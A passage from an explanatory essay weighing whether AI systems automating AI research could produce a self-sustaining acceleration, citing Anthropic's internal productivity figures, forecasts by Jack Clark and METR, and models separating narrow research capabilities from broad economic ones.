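Anthropic's other figures have also risen. When it compared the choices that its models and its researchers made at decision points in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Lines of merged code per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the productivity gain that staff reported, so much of the additional code probably added less than the code before it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become a constraint at the company.

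All of these numbers come from a company that sells the product it is measuring. They are still informative, because the rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as noise, but they mostly measure research inputs. A self-sustaining loop would have to show up in the results, as faster improvement without a matching increase in chips and staff. That is hard to observe while laboratories keep adding both.

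Forecasts about automation are easy to confuse with forecasts about acceleration. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its successor without help. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. These forecasts are compatible with Clark's, because an AI system might be able to build its successor alone but not much faster than people and machines do together.

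### From AI research to the rest of the economy

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not make the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the acceleration to continue. A machine can test within hours whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, and it can check mathematical proofs and software in a similar way. A new drug or teaching method takes much longer to test.

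Suppose the loop has a total of 1.3, as in the earlier example, so algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.4%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. AI research accelerates, while the skills most businesses need improve more and more slowly in percentage terms.

Hanson's argument depends on the broad kind, because his machine workers have to build, transport and repair things as well as write code. Any essential task they can't do becomes a weak link. Better algorithms could help remove weak links, for instance by making robots learn faster, but people or machines still have to make the robots. AI can also help design better chips, a feedback loop that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats separately from the one in software. This loop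 takes longer to complete than the software one because factories have to make the new chips.

The economy can strengthen the research loop in return. More useful AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This can push the total above 1 even when software alone falls short. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so the effect is already visible inside the industry. It is still hard to find in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported no impact from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

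A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. A system working only to improve its score on research tests might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. Many tasks that now lack enough training data would then become much easier to automate. Without such a discovery, AI companies' research could accelerate while their revenue did not, and they would depend on investors to pay for the chips needed for their next experiments.
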